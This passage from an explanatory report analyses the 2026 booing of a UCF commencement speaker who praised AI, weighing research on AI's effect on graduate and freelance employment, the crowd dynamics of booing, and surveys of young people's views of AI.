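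The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate, mainly because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even among occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which suggests that remote work is not the whole cause. The New York Fed's comparison stops in 2024, so it can't rule out a larger effect from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

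In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argued that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started the decline. This is a strong objection to AI as the original cause, but AI could still have prolonged the decline, and the payroll gap kept widening for more than three years.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers the summer when the UCF class entered the job market. It uses data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. The sample is people aged 22 to 25 who had finished a bachelor's degree and left school. Unemployment in this group is always almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year,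 so the paper compares 2026 with the four previous summers.

Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among these graduates compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. They then included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence against the more alarming predictions, including the warning by Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. It doesn't directly contradict the payroll study, though, because a film graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed even if companies have stopped hiring assistant editors. The survey also includes too few people in each age group and occupation to give precise results about particular jobs.

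In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, compared people aged 22 to 27 with and without four-year degrees. The graduates had much higher AI exposure, but unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. EPI concluded that AI was probably not behind the weak job market. The comparison could miss an effect of AI, however, because graduates who can't find professional work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, which would spread the harm to both groups.

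Results for the whole workforce also look reassuring. According to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey in 2025. Both of his findings can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a sharp fall in their employment hardly affects the total.

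### Checking the payroll result against public data

The ADP sample doesn't match the country as a whole, because it has many large firms and very few with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely within professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. The disagreement came mainly from education, health and public administration.

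Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made a separate check with public data. They compared the change in young people's employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. State employment records up to the end of 2025 showed a relative decline of about 16% for young people in exposed industries. The Current Population Survey up to September 2026 showed a relative decline of about 12% for those in exposed occupations. But the survey result shrank to about 2% when Meng and Chen gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, so it depends heavily on the weighting.

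Meng and Chen also applied their measure to earlier downturns. They found that young people in the same industries fell behind by about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI existed. Employers may simply cut junior hiring in jobs now exposed to AI whenever they become cautious. However, exposed industries also lost older workers in the earlier downturns, whereas this time employment of older workers held steady or grew slightly. That difference fits the theory that AI replaces beginners, but doesn't prove it.

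Caulfield and the graduates could have known only part of this on 8 May. The latest version of the payroll study had data up to September 2025 and reported a 16% relative decline after adjusting for differences between firms. In February, the same economists had published *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics who blamed higher interest rates. Serious but disputed research therefore supported the graduates. By the simpler measure above, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the case for remote work became stronger, and the rise in unemployment that many feared for that summer did not happen.

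### Freelance writers and artists

The most direct evidence about creative work comes from online platforms where clients hire freelancers for individual projects. Demand there can change quickly when a new tool appears, because a client who decides to use an image generator stops posting jobs. Researchers can also compare different kinds of work on the same platform over the same months, which helps separate the effects of AI from those of general economic conditions.

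*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes several of these studies. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and that postings for image creation fell by 17%. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic occupations lost work and earnings after image generators appeared. Teutloff and colleagues found falling demand for writing and translation, especially for short jobs.

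Experience did not always protect people. Hui and colleagues found losses even among high-quality freelancers, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse. In the payroll data, by contrast, experienced employees were largely unaffected. This may be because an experienced employee also trains colleagues, knows the company and deals with clients, while a freelancer sells a finished piece of work that a client can compare directly with an AI model's output. Teutloff and colleagues found that in machine learning and other fields where AI mostly assists people, skilled freelancers gained work and novices lost it.

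Freelancers who adopt AI can also end up competing with it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo used to take three to five days but now took AI "at most 15 minutes", and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. The sample is small, and the interviews record what freelancers believed about the market, but they suggest that mastering AI, as UCF advised, may not protect a designer's income.

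These studies are a limited guide to Orlando. A drop in postings on one platform can mean that clients went elsewhere. Small commissions also differ from jobs at animation studios or advertising agencies, where people revise work together for months. The studies that measured demand came out before the end of 2025, so they reflect the effects of older AI systems. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the size of the losses may have changed.

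### A new animator, journalist or video editor

The freelance evidence is the most relevant to an animator, and it gives good reason to expect fewer small illustration and design commissions. There is much less evidence about studio jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure of exposure to image generators and still found a relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs. But they combined many occupations, so the result may not apply to animation. Their main exposure scores are for language models, so an animator's tasks may score low even if a video generator can do some of them.

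A new journalist has more reason to worry about AI's effect on writing, and also faces an industry that was losing jobs long before ChatGPT. If a local paper doesn't replace a departing reporter, the cause could be AI, lost advertising or both, and none of these studies can separate the two. Communication graduates, a much larger group at UCF, were more likely to look for office jobs in many industries, so the payroll study is probably a better guide for them.

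The evidence is weakest for video editors like Lubin. Apart from Rahman's remarks, none of the research described here deals with them separately. Many people in film and video also work from project to project or for very small companies. The payroll study's main sample leaves out freelancers, part-time staff and firms founded after January 2021, so it would miss much of the work a new editor might find.

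Where the graduates look for work may matter as well. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 7% in the South, which includes Florida, compared with 13% in the Northeast and 21% in the West. A graduate who moves to Los Angeles for film or New York for publishing may find more jobs in those fields, but would be moving to a region where employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen more.

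A better study would follow arts graduates for several years after college, count freelance income as well as salaries, and compare employers that use AI for creative work with similar ones that don't. For now, Gansham's claim that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs is plausible for some of the work these graduates wanted, but unproven for most of it.

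## What the booing shows about graduates' opinion of AI

The boos at UCF are good evidence that a sizable number of graduates disliked hearing AI praised. It is hard to estimate how many from the noise, because people boo partly in response to one another and loudness rises slowly with the number of people booing. Surveys are a better guide, and they suggest that worry about AI and jobs was common among young people that spring, probably even in crowds that didn't boo.

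### How a crowd starts to boo

In *Booing* (1993), the sociologist Steven Clayman compared booing with applause. His examples came from US presidential debates, debates in Congress, television talk shows and British party conferences, according to *Claps and Claptrap* (Bull, 2016), a review of research on how audiences respond to speeches. Clayman found that applause usually begins promptly, because many people decide separately to clap at an obvious point in the speech. Booing usually begins after a delay, or after other noise such as jeering or shouting, because people listen to the rest of the audience before joining in.

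Clayman argues that people fear responding alone. Once a few others have started, joining them is safer, and not joining can become more isolating. He called this "mutual monitoring". It should produce a sound that builds in stages, whereas people deciding separately should produce a sudden burst that quickly reaches full volume.

404 Media reported murmurs and a pause before the first boos at UCF, which fits mutual monitoring. People who disliked the line would have learned from the murmurs that others did too, and the pause gave them time to respond. Mediaite also reported that the noise was still rising after Caulfield had turned to the platform. Fast Company, in the Government Technology reprint, wrote that the crowd booed "instantly", and NPR wrote "almost immediately", which sounds more like people deciding separately to boo. But a reporter summarizing the clip could easily call a delay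 of a second or two "instant", and none of these reports gives timings.

Alexander Rose Tyson remembered that no one person began the booing, according to a Times report reprinted in The Star. That is compatible with Clayman, because people can monitor each other without a ringleader. If 20 people in different parts of an arena murmur and 100 others boo a second later, someone sitting among them will probably hear a single collective noise.

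Research on applause suggests how this could happen across a large room. *The dynamics of audience applause* (Mann, Faria and Sumpter, 2013) tested several mathematical models of how clapping spread through audiences after academic presentations. Richard Mann, the lead researcher, explained in WAMC's *Why You're Clapping* (2013) that people became more likely to clap as they heard more clapping, but were responding to the volume in the room rather than copying their immediate neighbors. The study didn't cover booing, but if boos spread the same way, Tyson could have joined or heard a wave of booing without seeing where it began.

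The volume of booing is an unreliable measure of opinion. Suppose 800 of 1,600 graduates dislike a sentence, but all except a dozen of them will boo only after hearing someone else do it. The arena may fill with boos if those dozen start, but the speaker may hear none if they skip the ceremony, even though almost as many people in the audience dislike what she said.

Whether people boo also depends on who is sitting near them. In Scienceline's *Televised Debates*, Clayman discussed a 1988 election debate at which Republicans and Democrats sat in separate blocks, so everyone knew their neighbors agreed with them. He suggested mixing the two sides to discourage clapping and booing. UCF had divided its graduates by college, which put most of its artists, writers and filmmakers in one room. A graduate in game design could guess that the animators nearby had similar worries. The same 1,600 people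 might have made much less noise if they had been scattered among nurses and accountants.

Bull gives one reason to qualify Clayman's account. In a study of 11 speeches from the 2012 presidential election, he and a colleague found 48 instances of booing, all of which followed phrasing that speakers typically use to invite applause. A speaker's wording can therefore help a crowd boo together as well as clap together. In 45 cases, however, the audience was siding with the speaker against an opponent. Only three were directed at the speaker, as when Mitt Romney told a meeting of the civil rights group NAACP that he would eliminate Obamacare. Caulfield paused after a short, complete sentence, which gave her audience an obvious place to respond.

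The cheers that followed may be better evidence of individual opinion than the boos. They came after Caulfield said that AI had been absent from people's lives a few years earlier, which was the first half of a contrast with AI now being in everyone's hands. Contrasts are the most common way for British and American politicians to invite applause, but the invitation comes at the end, and the UCF crowd cheered halfway through. Bull calls such applause "uninvited", and one of its main causes is that listeners care strongly about what the speaker has just said. The cheers weren't fully independent, since the earlier boos had already shown people what their classmates thought. But they make it unlikely that the crowd was just enjoying a chance to heckle.

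### Why loudness is a poor count

There were only about 1,600 candidates in the program, so "thousands" could have booed, as 404 Media reported, only if many guests joined in. *UCF's Spring 2026 Commencement Set for May 8–9* (University of Central Florida, 2026) gives a higher weekend total than other reports, more than 10,700 degrees, but that still averages only about 1,800 for each of the six ceremonies.

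The sound can't show how many people booed either. Sound level is usually measured in decibels, which are logarithmic. If *N* people boo equally loudly and their sound waves don't line up, the total sound power is *N* times that of one person, and the level is 10 × log₁₀(*N*) decibels higher.

| People booing equally loudly | Decibels above one person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 |
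| 400 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 1,600 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 33 |

A crowd ten times as large, such as 1,000 booers instead of 100, is only 10 decibels louder, which listeners typically hear as roughly twice as loud. If half of the 1,600 candidates had stayed silent, the level would have dropped by 3 decibels, which most people would notice only if they heard the two sounds close together.

Real voices differ in loudness, which makes counting by ear even harder. Someone shouting at full volume can be more than 10 decibels louder than someone booing under their breath, enough to add as much sound as ten quiet booers. Recordings introduce further errors, because a phone in the stands picks up the nearest voices best and a microphone at the lectern may barely catch the back rows.

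The Sentinel's word "thunderous" could describe 400 people booing or 2,000, since 2,000 would be only 7 decibels louder. The boos could have come from a quarter of the graduates, from nearly all of them, or from a mixture of graduates and guests.

Silence doesn't clearly show what a graduate thought of AI either. According to the Miami Herald reprint, Dillon Delaney disliked the speech but didn't boo. Modar Kajo called AI an extraordinary tool, and someone with his views had little reason to clap alone while others booed. The reports mention no applause for the Industrial Revolution line itself, so Caulfield probably had few enthusiastic supporters in the room, or few willing to stand out.

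Crowd noise can still be informative when researchers have enough of it. Goode and Bull (2020) argue that audience responses to political speeches can help show how voters' attitudes to presidential candidates are developing. But candidates give many speeches to many crowds, so researchers can compare the responses. UCF provides only one speech and one crowd, so the closest substitute is how crowds responded to other speakers who discussed AI that spring.

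### Other speakers and other crowds

Three other speakers with strong ties to AI addressed graduates within about a week of Caulfield.

| Speaker and date | Graduates | Remarks on AI | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Malachowsky, co-founder of Nvidia, 1 May | University of Florida, all fields | It affects nearly every part of the economy and society, and these graduates are ready for it | No reports of booing in the national round-ups |
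| Gloria Caulfield, 8 May | UCF, arts and communication | It is the next Industrial Revolution | Loud boos |
| Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, 9 May | UCF, mainly engineering, computer science and optics | Not reported | No reports of booing in the national round-ups |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, 10 May | Carnegie Mellon, all fields | It will expand human knowledge, and graduates should help shape it | Big cheers for a line about AI's origins there |

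Peter Lee's speech would be the best comparison to Caulfield's, because he spoke in the same arena a day later. According to University of Central Florida's *Spring Commencement* (2026), his job at Microsoft is to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, and he co-wrote *The AI Revolution in Medicine*. Unlike Caulfield, he had spent his career in computing, and most of his audience had technical degrees. But press coverage of the season focused on speakers who were booed, and it doesn't include what he said. Round-ups by NPR, the Associated Press and Fast Company all mention Caulfield but not Lee. He probably wasn't booed as heavily as she was, but that may be because he hardly mentioned AI.

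Huang's speech is better documented. He told graduates that no generation had entered the world with "more powerful tools — or greater opportunities", and urged them to "run. Don't walk." (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026). This was at least as optimistic as anything the reports quote from Caulfield. He also said the answer was "not to fear the future" but to guide it wisely and spread its benefits widely (NVIDIA, *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution*, 2026).

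The university and Nvidia both had reasons to leave out any hostile reaction, just as MTSU left the boos out of its account of Scott Borchetta's speech. The independent evidence that the crowd liked Huang comes from Dave Lee's column in The Royal Gazette, which reported the cheers and said Huang seemed popular.

Malachowsky spoke a week before Caulfield, so her clip can't have influenced his audience. Mainstreet Daily News' *UF celebrates 7,000 graduates at spring University-Wide Commencement* (2026) estimated that 7,000 graduates were in the university's football stadium that night. He was an engineering alumnus with a campus building named after him, and he began by saying that the campus had changed his life, according to University of Florida's *Chris Malachowsky delivers 2026 University-Wide Commencement Address* (2026). He complimented the graduates when he reached AI, telling them,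 "You are not walking into the AI era empty-handed," according to University of Florida's *Gator Engineer Alumnus inspires graduates*.

Field of study could explain some of the difference. Caulfield spoke to artists and communicators, and many of Borchetta's graduates had studied media. At Marquette, some graduates booed Chris Duffey of Adobe. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) quotes only one of them by name, Sami Wargo, a digital media major who said she had joined other students around her in booing. But arts and humanities students graduated at Carnegie Mellon too, and Eric Schmidt's crowd in Arizona came from across the university. Clayman's remarks about seating suggest that the concentration of worried students may matter more than their presence alone.

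The choice of speaker could also explain the booing. Huang and Malachowsky co-founded Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, and each spoke about his audience's university. Caulfield had neither advantage. But expertise did not always prevent booing, since Borchetta knew the music business and Schmidt had run Google, and both were booed. Duffey was booed even though Marquette said his speech was not about AI, so some students were evidently objecting to what he represented.

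The speakers differed in tone. Huang and Malachowsky flattered their audiences while praising AI. Caulfield praised the technology first and told the graduates only later that they would play a part in it. Borchetta was confrontational, and his crowd grew louder after he told them to deal with it. Schmidt called his graduates' fears rational, but the booing continued.

Huang differed from Caulfield in all of these respects, and his graduates had better job prospects, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. A fair test would require giving the same speech to two different crowds. The known cases are also a biased selection, because a speech becomes news when people boo it. The round-ups mention boos at only a handful of the 25 or more classes in Schlott's count, so most graduates who heard about AI seem not to have booed.

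### What the surveys found

A good survey avoids many of these problems. Researchers choose the respondents, who then answer without hearing how anyone else has answered, and a quiet person counts as much as a loud one. These were the main results that journalists cited when they tried to explain the booing:

| Survey | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Institute of Politics, 2025 | College students | About 70% see AI as a threat to their job prospects |
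| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Generation Z | 81% say AI will decrease job opportunities |
| Pew Research Center, March | US adults | Half are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| Gallup, April 2026 | Ages 14 to 29 | More anger than a year earlier, less excitement and hope |

The Harvard and Gallup results come from Hollingsworth and Gecker's Associated Press report, the Quinnipiac result from NPR, and the Pew result from the Sentinel. Generation Z usually means people born between about 1997 and 2012, so it includes most of UCF's graduates.

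In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of young people expected AI to reduce job opportunities, which doesn't mean that they dislike AI. Someone can expect fewer jobs and still enjoy using AI, or think that its medical benefits will outweigh the job losses. The rise from Harvard's 70% to Quinnipiac's 81% isn't necessarily a trend, because the two polls measured different things. Harvard's result concerns college students' own prospects, while Quinnipiac's concerns job opportunities in general, among a group that includes people who never went to college.

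A national poll may include only a small number of people from Generation Z, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a majority as large as 81%. With a random sample of 150, for example, that result would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, giving a range of about 75% to 87%.

Gallup's survey is more useful for judging feelings, because it asked about anger, excitement and hope, and compared the answers with those of a year earlier. Hollingsworth and Gecker give no percentages for these emotions, so it's unclear from their report whether the change was large. But the direction of the change matches what Kareen Gill, a recent political science graduate of American University, told NPR. She said her generation had been excited about AI at first, when it was a "cool thing" that could write an essay, but did not want it "messing with our job prospects".

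Another Quinnipiac result may help explain the hostility to executives on commencement stages. Only 5% of Americans thought the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests. A graduate who did not think so would have had little reason to trust a business leader who said AI would turn out well, even one like Caulfield who had never worked for an AI company.

Dislike of AI also extended beyond the arts. Maggie Simmons, a molecular biology and Spanish student at the University of Denver who wanted to become a pediatrician, told NPR her gut reaction was that she would have booed too. Her reasons included damage to the environment, harm to Black and minority communities, and the lack of regulation.

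Given the surveys, UCF's graduates probably held typical opinions of AI for their age. But if most young people expected AI to reduce jobs, many of the graduates who listened quietly to Malachowsky or cheered Huang probably expected it too. Such worries may be necessary for a crowd to boo a speaker over AI, but they are clearly not enough. Something else has to prompt the booing, such as the speaker's wording or a few people willing to start.

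### The Instagram poll

News 6 reported that about 88% of respondents to its Instagram poll chose "get it out of here" and 12% supported AI. It presented the result as evidence of young people's "mixed feelings", although the vote was lopsided.

The poll is weak evidence about young people in general. The station didn't report how many people had responded or how it knew their ages. Respondents chose whether to vote, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do so, a bias that more votes would not correct. If the station's followers were evenly divided over AI, but those who disliked it were a little over seven times as likely to vote, the result would be the 88% to 12% that News 6 found.

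The poll's two options also left no room for a moderate opinion. Some respondents told the station that AI could help if people used it responsibly, a view that fits neither "get it out of here" nor simple support. The poll and the booing both reflect the reactions of people who felt strongly enough to respond and had only crude ways to do it.

### Do students boo what they use?

Some commentators thought the graduates were being inconsistent. Rogelberg made this charge in Fortune, under a headline saying that the "wave of hate" had not stopped students from using AI to cheat on exams. She cited a 2026 study by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, which found that 57% of US college students used AI in their coursework weekly and 20% used it daily. Gallup's Generation Z survey found that about half of respondents used AI daily or weekly. In his essay for Microsoft, Brad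 Smith said that young people had led the adoption of new digital technologies for half a century, and cited a company study that found the same pattern with AI.

These figures show that AI use is common, but not that most users cheat. Many instructors allow AI for some tasks, and a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem would count as a user. Rogelberg's evidence of cheating is mostly anecdotal. Her main example is Jacob Shelley, a law professor at Western University in Canada, who became convinced that many of his students had cheated when 8% of the class got perfect scores on the multiple-choice section of an exam. Many had either struggled with the essays or included material he had never taught. He may well be right, but his class has no connection to UCF.

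National figures also can't show that the same people booed and used AI. If UCF's graduates resembled the students in the Lumina study, about 43% of them, or nearly 700 people, used AI for coursework less than weekly or never. By the formula above, booing by those 700 alone could have been less than 4 decibels quieter than booing by the whole class. Some UCF students, such as Emkay Manfull, had given up AI. Many of the booers probably did use it, but nobody has counted them.

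The charge is weaker than it sounds, even against those who did. Rogelberg's article includes a reply from Maitraye Das, a computer science professor at Northeastern University who studies students' attitudes to AI. Das found that students feared AI would harm their critical thinking but kept using it because "the cost of not using it felt higher to them". They worried about a precarious job market and about classmates who would use AI to get ahead.

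Students may use AI to keep up with classmates who use it. Suppose every student in a class would prefer that nobody used AI, because they would all learn more. If the others use it anyway, a student who refuses may need three hours for an assignment that takes everyone else one, and may get a lower grade. Using AI can then be the sensible choice for each student, although all of them would be happier if they could agree to stop. A student in that position can use AI every day and still sincerely boo a speaker who celebrates it.

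Employers also press graduates to use AI. Wargo had applied for about 30 jobs without success when she spoke to the Associated Press. She said many of the advertisements asked applicants to "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it and she didn't know what the phrase meant. If she learns to use AI to get a job, that won't show that she has come to like it.

Familiarity with AI may even make people more critical of it. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist who worked on the Quinnipiac poll, told NPR that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs despite knowing AI better than others. In a survey by GoTo, a company that sells communication and IT software, 46% of Generation Z workers felt that AI was making them dumber, compared with 39% of all workers. These workers could know AI well and still consistently criticize it for what they thought it was doing to them.

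Das's reply doesn't account for every student, because some use AI willingly. A student who has a chatbot write a whole essay to free up an evening can't blame competition alone. Das herself describes students' behavior as cognitive dissonance, a conflict between what people believe and what they do. She found that some justified using AI secretly by telling themselves that everyone else did too. Pressure makes this cheating easier to understand, but it is still dishonest.

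Still, the charge of hypocrisy would apply only to someone who used AI while believing that nobody should. Ethan Lubin, who booed, objected to companies using AI to replace artists, so he could edit his next video with AI without contradicting himself.
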